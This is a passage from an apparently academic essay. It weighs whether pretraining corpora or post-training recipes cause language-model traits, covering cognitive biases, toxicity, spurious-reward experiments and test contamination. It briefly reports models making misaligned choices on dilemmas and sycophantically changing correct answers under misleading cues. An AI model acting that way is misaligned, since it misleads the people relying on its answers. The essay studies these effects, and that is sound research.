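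These results make it hard to separate the effects of the corpus from those of the recipe. If a corpus is just a collection of documents, two models can have the same corpus and different traits because they were trained on the documents in a different order, much as a cell can join the same exons in a different order and produce a different messenger RNA. We could define the corpus as an ordered sequence, or we could treat the order as part of the recipe. Either is reasonable, but the choice determines whether we attribute the 19 points to the corpus or to the recipe.

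Minder and colleagues also raised the share of safety examples in the instruction data from 0 to 60 per cent. This had little effect on results on the dilemmas, and the differences between corpora remained. But the early comments improved those results only if the instruction data used the same persona as the comments. The matching data look more like a permissive cause, since they let the corpus have its effect.

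### What moves the relation between two losses

A corpus can make a difference without being the main source of differences, so it helps to vary other causes alongside it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did so, though the effect they studied is not a trait in the ordinary sense. They measured each model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Plotting one against the other for many checkpoints gives a curve of roughly this form:

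L_test ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach, and K and κ describe the curve's shape. If two models predict general text equally well, the one trained on the corpus with the lower curve does better on the tests.

The researchers changed the corpus, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens), the network design, the model's size, the length of text it processes at once and the optimiser settings, then checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, only changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. The models below have about the same number of weights, and each was trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a corpus of educational web pages, C4 is a more general web corpus, and Llama and Mamba are two quite different network designs.

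| Corpus | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

All four are about equally good at predicting general text. Changing the corpus shifts the test loss by 0.74 or 0.87, while changing the design shifts it by at most 0.16.

Most of the gap between the corpora's averages comes from one of the five tests, a set of exam-style questions called MMLU, on which the Llama models' losses were 2.24 and 5.33. But the C4 models did slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense, so we can't conclude that FineWeb-Edu makes models more capable in general.

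Size seems unimportant here only because of the effect that Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose. A larger model usually has a lower loss on both kinds of text, so it moves along the curve without leaving it. Size does affect the test loss itself. A Llama model with 365 million weights had a test loss of 4.36 on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 4.04 for one with 417 million.

The result also depends on how far the researchers varied each cause. They trained their own models on only three corpora and couldn't test every combination. Some models trained by others did not fit the expected curves, possibly because they use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. The researchers left out runs with the Adam optimiser, which mostly failed to produce a usable model. Weber's survival condition would justify leaving them out.

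### Phases that do not vary

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied phases of model behavior that seemed not to depend on the corpus. They used 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, across three network designs and two corpora, The Pile and OpenWebText. At each checkpoint they tried to predict the probability the model gave to a word from three simple facts: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the words before it.

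The models all went through the same phases. Early in training, a word's probability depended more and more on how common it was. That influence then declined while the influence of the preceding four words grew, before both levelled off. The pattern was much the same when the researchers counted words in the corpus that a model had not been trained on. They also trained 18 models themselves, using three designs but the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, these models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across designs.

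The order of the phases doesn't vary among these models, so by Waters's definition it has no actual difference-maker. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. That is plausible, but all their models had the same task, so it can only be a potential difference-maker here. The corpus may be another potential difference-maker. Both corpora were ordinary text, in which some words are far more common than others and many sequences recur. If somebody shuffled all the words in a corpus, a model could still learn which were common, but the preceding four words would be almost useless for predicting the next one, so the later phase would presumably never come.

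The timing of the phases did vary. Among the models trained on The Pile, the larger ones generally reached each phase earlier, while in the pair of GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, the larger one reached them later. Smaller models also kept relying more on how common a word was. Some details therefore have actual difference-makers, but the comparison doesn't isolate them because the two families differ in more than their corpora. The non-standard designs were small and only briefly trained, so larger versions might behave differently.

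All of this is consistent with the finding that the corpus changes the relation between two losses. The corpus can determine how well a model answers exam questions without changing the order in which it learns simple patterns.

### From a difference to a dial

Comparing four corpora can show that the corpus makes a difference to a trait, but not that it gives the fine-grained control that INF describes. If we count the base models' four scores on the article questions as four outcomes, the corpus has a specificity of 2 bits, which is the maximum for four corpora. Four runs on a single corpus would probably also give four slightly different scores, and with one run per corpus we can't subtract that variation.

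The four corpora don't form a scale either. One lacks most text about AI, and two others contain extra text of opposite kinds, so nobody can work out from them what effect the alignment documents would have at half a per cent or 3 per cent.

Two experiments with toxic text come closer to a scale. In Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the researchers filtered The Pile more and more strictly, keeping 99.1, 97.4 and 90.8 per cent of it. Compared with a model trained on the whole corpus, the toxicity of the models' writing fell by an average of about 2, 9 and 18 per cent across three measures. (One of the three rose again slightly under the strictest of these filters.)

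Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went the other way and added toxic text. They began with C4, which contains little of it, and added posts from the online forum 4chan until these made up 25 per cent of the corpus, in steps of 5. They trained two models at each step. Up to 20 per cent, more 4chan text made the base models' writing more toxic, so over that range the corpus worked rather like a dial. After post-training, the toxicity scores (out of 100) looked different:

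| Share of 4chan text | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

With DPO, adding some toxic text to the pretraining corpus made the finished model less toxic, but adding more eventually started to reverse this. The corpus still gives some control over toxicity, though different shares of toxic text can lead to nearly the same score. With supervised fine-tuning, the scores differ by less than 2 points, so the corpus gives hardly any control. The corpus's causal specificity for toxicity therefore depends on the post-training method.

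Li and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that a base model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly from other things, which makes toxicity easier for later training to suppress. This might also explain why the misalignment corpus led to a better finished model than the unfiltered one, but it can't be the whole explanation, because adding misalignment documents late led to a worse one. The 4chan experiment also varied corpus length along with toxicity. The researchers kept the amount of C4 text fixed, so the corpora with more toxic text were longer, by up to about a quarter.

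In a graded experiment on misaligned choices, researchers would vary one feature of the corpus, such as the share of alignment documents, in perhaps eleven steps. They would remove as much ordinary text as they added, to keep the length fixed, and hold constant the order of the other documents and the stage at which the new ones appear. They would need several runs at each step, and would need to put every base model through more than one post-training recipe, since a single recipe can hide or reverse the effect. They would also need to measure other traits to find out whether the feature they varied affects anything besides misaligned choices.

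Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000. Eleven steps with three runs each would therefore cost nearly $1.2 million, a lot for a university group but little for a large developer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) avoids this expense by varying the proportions of a small artificial corpus, and describes the equivalent experiment in natural language as computationally prohibitive.

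Repeated runs matter because chance limits how precisely a developer can control a model through its corpus. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of models with a billion weights varied between runs on the same corpus, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. If misalignment scores vary as much, a developer who trains one model per corpus could hardly distinguish corpora whose average scores are less than about 4 points apart. The range from 9 to 51 per cent would then contain only about ten distinguishable levels, or a little over 3 bits, however finely the developer adjusted the corpus.

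Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. Some of the corpora mix two sources in proportions of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The researchers tested only general ability, but they released the models, so somebody could measure behavioural traits in them without pretraining anything. However, the largest has only a billion weights, and a corpus that seems to have little effect on a trait in these models might have a large effect in bigger ones. The gap that Minder and colleagues found between early and late comments grew from 4 points to 19 with a larger model and more text.

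## Two base models with their instruction data exchanged

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, so their results can't show whether the corpus or the post-training has more influence on a trait. To compare the two, researchers have to vary both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two base models normally paired with different instruction data and fine-tuned each one on both datasets separately. They concluded that pretraining shapes a model's cognitive biases more than instruction data does.

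### Measuring a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. People who show the framing effect, for example, prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate, although the two are equally good. To test a language model for a bias, researchers ask it a neutral question and then the same question with added text that should not change the answer. In one test for anchoring, they ask the model what share of some testing equipment to give to a new protocol. In the second version, they first ask whether the share will be more than 74 per cent.

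For 30 of the 32 biases in the experiment, the score in simplified form is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the model's answer to the neutral version and a₂ its answer to the other. The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias that people show. If a model answers 50 per cent without the anchor and 70 per cent with it, k is −1 and the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. A score of zero means no bias, and a negative score means the opposite bias. Each of these biases had 1,000 tests across 200 scenarios.

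The other two were the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a more valuable uncertain one, and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For these, the score is the difference between the two versions in how often the model picks a particular answer.

### The exchange

The base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have about 7 and 11 billion weights. Their developers had already fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, a much larger collection of single questions and answers from over a thousand language tasks. On belief bias, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. Both the base model and the instruction data differed, so either could have caused the difference in scores.

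Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained all four combinations, three times each, after cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu. To save money they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, LoRA adds the product of two thin blocks, one with r columns and the other with r rows. They tried values of r from 64 to 512, which would mean training 3 to 25 per cent as many parameters as the block contains.

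These are the average scores for four of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect and belief bias follow the base model. Loss aversion, weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, follows the instruction data. The halo effect, letting one good trait influence the whole judgement, depends on the combination of the two. Tulu data gives a higher halo score than Flan data in OLMo, but a lower one in T5.

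Belief bias is a fairly good example of the difference between permissive and instructive causes. Before fine-tuning, both base models scored close to zero on it (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). Fine-tuning on either dataset gave OLMo a negative score and T5 a positive one. So fine-tuning was the permissive cause, which let a bias appear, and the base model was the instructive cause, which determined the bias's direction.

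### Random seeds as a cause

A random seed is a number from which a computer generates the random choices in a training run, which here were the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's added parameters. Changing only the seed sometimes changed a bias greatly. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Yet all three answered 45 or 46 per cent of MMLU's exam questions correctly, so a test of general ability alone would not have shown this difference.

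A seed passes Woodward's test for a cause, and may even satisfy his condition INF rather well. If the computer repeats everything else exactly, each seed leads to one set of bias scores, and different seeds lead to different sets. But choosing a seed is a very poor way to control the scores. We can't predict the scores for seed 9 from those for seed 8, and a small change to the dataset could alter both. The relation is specific but not stable, and a developer can exploit it only by training several models and keeping the best.

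Itzhak and colleagues assumed from the outset that pretraining creates a latent bias and that seeds affect only how it shows itself, causing mild fluctuations. To support this, they compared their averages over three seeds with the scores of the original finished models and found correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are moderate, so seeds could still matter a good deal.

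### Grouping the models by their biases

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues wrote each model's 32 scores as a list, or bias vector, and measured the distances between the vectors. If the base model matters most, two models with the same base should be close together even when their instruction data differ. The silhouette score summarises this for a whole grouping. For each model it is

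s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. The average over all the models lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means tighter, better separated groups.

| Grouping | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
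| By instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| By K-means | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

K-means is an algorithm that groups the vectors without using any information about how the models were made. Grouping by base model does as well as K-means and much better than grouping by instruction data, which does little better than chance. When the researchers used a separate score for each scenario, grouping by instruction data did beat chance, with a silhouette score of 0.034, but grouping by base model still scored higher, at 0.066.

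All these silhouette scores are low, however. Two models with the same base were only about 11 per cent closer together than two with different bases. Seeds are a large part of the reason. We used the scores that Itzhak and colleagues published for each run to divide up the variance among the twelve models, added over all 32 biases. About 20 per cent of the variance is associated with the base model, 13 per cent with the instruction data and 11 per cent with the combination of the two. The remaining 56 per cent is between models that differ only in their seed. With three runs per combination, chance adds about 7 points to each of the first three figures, which would otherwise be roughly 13, 6 and 4 per cent.

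The base model therefore accounts for about twice as much of the variance as the instruction data, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion. But their description of the seeds' effect as small is hard to accept. The ranking also doesn't hold for every bias. Exchanging the base model changed the average score more than exchanging the data for 18 of the 32 biases and less for 13, with one tie.

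As a check, the researchers analysed six models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or another set of conversations, ShareGPT. Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping them by instruction data. Those teams had trained all the weights, so the main result is probably not just a product of LoRA. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the best possible grouping would match the base models by chance one time in ten.

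### Lewontin's bricks and mortar

It is a mistake to read those percentages as the shares of a model's bias that come from pretraining and from fine-tuning. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974). If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each one's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argued that genes and environment are like the mortar mixer and the bricklayer, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

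Geneticists had responded by dividing up differences in height instead of height itself. This is the analysis of variance, which starts from the equation

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's score and μ is the population's average. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, which is whatever is specific to that combination of genes and environment, and e is everything left over. The percentages above come from the same calculation, with the base model in place of genes, the instruction data in place of the environment and the seed in place of e.

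Lewontin objected that G, E and μ are averages over the genes and environments that the population happens to contain. As with Waters's difference-makers, a gene that everyone shares explains none of the variance. So the result describes one population at one time, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if somebody changed the genes or the environment. Lewontin called the equation's apparent separation of the causes "a pure illusion". We need the norm of reaction instead, a table of the trait that each genotype would have in each environment. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a relative of Morgan's fruit fly, the strains whose larvae survived best at one temperature were often not the best at another.

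Giving both base models the same instruction data can increase the variance in the halo effect, even though it removes one source of differences. If we train both on Tulu, they score 0.31 and 0.00, and the variance is about twice what it was across all four combinations. If we train both on Flan, they score almost the same, 0.12 and 0.11. The effect of holding one cause fixed therefore depends on the value we fix it at.

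Lewontin accepted one exception. If the two causes add up, so that exchanging the data changes the score by the same amount in every base model, the size of each effect no longer depends on the mixture in the population. The framing effect is close to additive, since Tulu adds 0.05 in OLMo and 0.02 in T5. But the exchange experiment covers only two base models and two datasets, and there could be more interaction over a wider range.

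### Northcott's greenhouse

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues that we can ask which cause is stronger as long as we say what we are comparing the cause with, though Lewontin's argument might suggest giving up the question. The strength of a cause is then the difference it makes compared with a chosen alternative, against a fixed background, much like the size of an effect in Woodward's theory.

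Northcott imagines a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, who can afford to replace only one of them. The yields per plant are:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The farmer should buy the new strain, which adds 4 units, while the new greenhouse would add only 2. But both strains have an average yield of 5, so an analysis of variance gives the strain no effect. The greenhouses average 6 and 4, so the analysis ranks the greenhouse as the stronger cause. The ranking is wrong because it includes the combination of new strain and new greenhouse, which the farmer can't afford.

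Northcott is a little unfair to the method here. He says it would lead the farmer to buy the new greenhouse, but the new greenhouse has the lower average, so nobody would buy it on that basis. A full analysis would also give the interaction a sum of squares of 16, compared with 4 for the greenhouse and 0 for the strain, and a statistician would take that as a warning not to rely on the averages. His main point still holds, because the farmer can't answer their question from the averages.

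Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, adds that people usually care about the level of an effect, not its variance. A developer who has fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu and wants less loss aversion doesn't need to know what share of the variance goes with pretraining. Switching the instruction data to Flan would lower the loss aversion score from 0.19 to −0.09, while switching the base model to T5 would lower it only to 0.17. For the framing effect, switching to T5 would lower the score by 0.39 and switching to Flan by only 0.05. On this view, relative to these alternatives, the instruction data is the stronger cause of this model's loss aversion and the base model is the stronger cause of its framing effect. There is no further fact about which matters more for biases in general.

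### What "pretraining" covers

OLMo and T5 differ in corpus, size, tokenizer and network design. They also had different pretraining tasks, since T5 learned to fill gaps in a text and OLMo to predict the next token. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences set the direction of belief bias. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a related complaint about Lewontin's own examples from agriculture. We can know that two varieties of a crop differ without knowing which measurable factors make them differ, and Taylor thinks the examples obscure how hard it is to find those factors. Like the names of two crop varieties, "OLMo" and "T5" are labels that don't identify the factors responsible for the difference.

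Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are more alike in size and design, so the check on them makes the corpus a somewhat more likely explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the corpus affected test losses far more than the network design did also supports this explanation, though a test loss is not a cognitive bias. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one design on different corpora, which would have settled the matter, but thought it too expensive.

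The instruction data may also have had less influence than it would in ordinary use. The original T5, with all its weights fine-tuned on the whole of Flan, scored 0.50 on belief bias, 0.90 on in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group) and 0.86 on status quo bias. The versions trained with LoRA on the reduced Flan recovered more than 85 per cent of the gain on MMLU, but averaged only 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19 on these biases.

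More training can weaken the influence of the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied models that score other models' responses. They asked what the greatest thing ever is, in one word, and compared the scores for every possible answer. Models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement, such as "freedom", than models built on Gemma did, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers then trained their own pairs on identical data. The gap narrowed as they used more data, and closing it took roughly 100,000 human preferences. With a third base model, Qwen, that many did not close it. The share that belongs to the base model therefore depends on how much training follows. The base model and the recipe are also hard to separate, because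 a developer who uses a Llama-based model to score a Gemma-based model's responses brings Llama's pretraining into Gemma's post-training.

Tulu and Flan are both general collections, and neither was an attempt to remove a bias. Purpose-made data can do more. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied a different kind of bias, the habit of giving the same answer when many would do. Asked to choose a random popular butterfly, a later model called Olmo-3-7B nearly always chose the monarch. They called such a habit deep if the answer usually survived when they put the question into an everyday setting, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not. They then measured how common each was at successive stages of training, across 4,442 questions:

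| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that pretraining mostly sets the deep biases. Total bias hardly changes with fine-tuning, but the answers a model is biased towards can change. Even among the deepest biases after supervised fine-tuning, the top answer matched the base model's in only 62 per cent of cases. For a random big cat, for example, the base model's top answer was the lion and the fine-tuned model's was the tiger.

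They also trained the fine-tuned model further on 60 questions, each with many different answers. This removed about two-fifths of the deep biases and about two-fifths of the shallow ones. Deep biases fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, because there were fewer deep biases to begin with. The researchers take the smaller fall to show that deep biases are harder to remove. Rewriting the model's standing instructions did remove a smaller share of the deep biases (15 per cent) than of the shallow ones (23 per cent).

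Other traits depend far more visibly on fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) followed a model from one training stage to the next. It found that, on questions the model could answer correctly, misleading cues changed its answer 5.3 per cent of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent afterwards. Testing whether different instruction data would have given a different result requires exchanging the data, as Itzhak and colleagues did.

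### The corpus inside the weights

Even a perfect exchange experiment would compare instruction data with pretrained weights, not with the corpus, which acts only through them. With the recipe fixed, the chain rule therefore divides the information in the weights into two parts:

I(T; W) = I(T; C) + I(T; W | C)

T is the trait, W the pretrained weights and C the corpus. We get the weights by pretraining on corpora that we choose. The last term is the information the weights give about the trait when the corpus is already known. This information comes from everything else that shaped the weights, such as the seed, the network design and the order of the data.

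Suppose a developer pretrains one design on two corpora with two seeds each, and the four base models lead to four different levels of a bias. If the four models are equally likely, the weights supply 2 bits, of which the corpus supplies 1. If instead the two seeds for each corpus lead to the same level, the weights supply 1 bit, all of it from the corpus. The corpus could not score higher than the weights in either case, because the weights already contain whatever it contributes.

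DNA and splicing are not related in this way, because a cell's splicing factors are not a product of the gene whose RNA they splice. Either can therefore supply more information about the message than the other. Comparing the weights with the corpus is more like comparing RNA with the DNA the cell copied it from. Waters avoided treating RNA and DNA as competitors by considering one step at a time, and the same approach works here. We can first ask how far the corpus, the design and the seed each determine the weights' later effects, and then how far the weights and the instruction data determine the finished model's biases.

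Pretraining seeds may contribute little to differences in general abilities. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pretraining runs of small models, with up to 410 million weights, and describes their development as highly consistent, apart from some outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between models that differ only in their seed. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. But consistent abilities don't guarantee consistent traits. MMLU scores also hardly varied between the seeds that Itzhak and colleagues used for fine-tuning, while some of the biases changed sign.

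Inherited weights may also carry the effects of earlier post-training. Christian and colleagues started their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, though they found the same difference in the base models. Without a check like that, a trait that seems to come from the inherited weights rather than the new recipe might come from the previous recipe.

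## Random rewards that improve one model family: the spurious-reward experiments

Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data but did not study rewards, the other main part of a post-training recipe. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with five different rewards. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, became much better at a mathematics test even with random rewards, which rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so it looks as if the inherited weights determine the trait here and the recipe merely lets it appear.

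### Five rewards

The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems. For each problem the model writes several responses, 16 in this case, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. An algorithm called GRPO then works out an advantage for each response:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the response's reward, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 responses get the same reward, the update doesn't change the model.

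Shao and colleagues kept the problems and settings fixed and changed only which responses received a reward of 1. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in the MATH-500 test. The table gives its gains after 300 training steps, in percentage points.

| Reward | Responses that earn a 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those with the answer the model gave most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
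| Wrong | Those with a particular wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with rewards based on either correct answers or majority votes, and OLMo2-7B improved only with rewards based on correct answers.

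Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checking, give a formula that shows why the random result is so odd. The average reward for a response is

E(r | c) = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)c

where c is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. ρ⁺ is the probability that an incorrect response earns the reward, and ρ⁻ the probability that a correct one misses it. The part in brackets, J, measures how strongly the reward favours correct responses. A perfect checker has a J of 1. With random rewards, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are both one half, so J is 0, and correct responses do no better than incorrect ones. One analysis in the survey predicts that a model will then drift without learning, and that it will get worse if J is negative.

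### Writing code without running it

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65 per cent of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output because it could not run the code. These answers were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to more than 90 per cent.

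Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by encouraging the habit. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 22 points. But code can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained as much on MATH-500 as before when they rewarded only wrong answers without Python. The same restriction removed the gain from format rewards.

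Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Here the limit was 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which it can easily pass. They show that the other effects of random rewards cancel out on average, but clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones. Common habits therefore become more common, whether or not they help. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs still improved by chance.

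### Had the test leaked into the corpus?

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. Graphcore Research gives a figure of 64.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which would cut the gain from random rewards to 6 or 7 points and the gain from correct ones to about 14. Shao and colleagues themselves found that putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin before each problem raised the untrained model's score to 68.8 per cent. That is only 2 points below its score after training with random rewards. (Other irrelevant text did not always help.)

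Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and often answered them correctly without seeing the whole question. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any.

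Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly made it worse. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, but such gains largely disappeared on the 2025 competition, which took place after the model's release. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

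*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside Qwen and identifies layers through which the model seems to retrieve them after training with spurious rewards. But it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model had learned to solve would also meet that definition, so these tests are weaker evidence of leakage than Wu and colleagues' truncated problems.

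Other researchers have found gains that leakage does not easily explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of logic task. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found gains outside contaminated settings and doubt that clipping explains them. They propose that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it writes fewer incorrect responses that the rewards could reinforce.

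Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that proposal with two checkpoints of one OLMo model. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had seen another 5 billion tokens of selected text. The researchers had each checkpoint write responses to synthetic arithmetic problems and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on exactly the same responses and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination:

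| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. Since each comparison used the same set, the number of rewarded incorrect responses can't explain the difference. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were synthetic.

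A single run can account for most of an average gain, though. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 of the 72 points gained by all 16 runs together, so the other fifteen improved by an average of about 0.4 points. The last row doesn't depend on a single run, since the average gain without the best run is still nearly 12 points. These results may also reconcile Mao and colleagues with Wu and colleagues, who found random rewards unreliable on fresh problems but did not show that they never work.

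The contamination dispute is important for judging whether Qwen can do mathematics, but less so for causal selection, because memorised answers and a habit of writing code would both have been in the weights before the first reward.

### Permissive and instructive causes

Biologists use the distinction between permissive and instructive causes mainly when they study how one part of an embryo affects another. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg, and the embryo grew two heads. Calcott (2017) explains in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* that biologists first supposed the transplanted cells supplied the instructions for building a head. Further experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build one and needed only a trigger, so the transplant was a permissive cause rather than an instructive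 one.

Woodward had suggested that permissive causes are simply less specific than instructive ones. Calcott objects that this comparison depends on irrelevant details. If a radio is on half the time, the dial supplies more bits than the switch only when there are more than four stations, but the switch just turns the radio on or off however many stations there are. The comparison between DNA and polymerase has the same problem.

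Calcott asks how one cause changes the effect of another. A radio dial with eight stations supplies 3 bits of information when the radio is on and none when it is off, so the power switch changes the dial's effect. In an embryo, a permissive signal switches cells between outcomes they are already prepared for, and an instructive cause controls what that switch does. The parts of the genome that regulate a cell's response to a signal can therefore be instructive even if they don't code for any protein.

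In *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, Bourrat (2019) replies that Calcott relied too heavily on one aspect of Woodward's notion of specificity and wrongly rejected a direct comparison of the two causes. In a later rejoinder, Bourrat accepts that some permissive causes are switches of this kind. But most of the biologists Bourrat quotes use "permissive" to mean little more than a background condition, so the word may have more than one meaning. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott answers that Bourrat has confused the distinction with others that are not equivalent.

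Bourrat seems right that biologists use the word in more than one way, but this doesn't make Calcott's distinction less useful. We can ask both whether a reward is only a background condition and whether the inherited weights control its effect.

### Is the reward only a switch?

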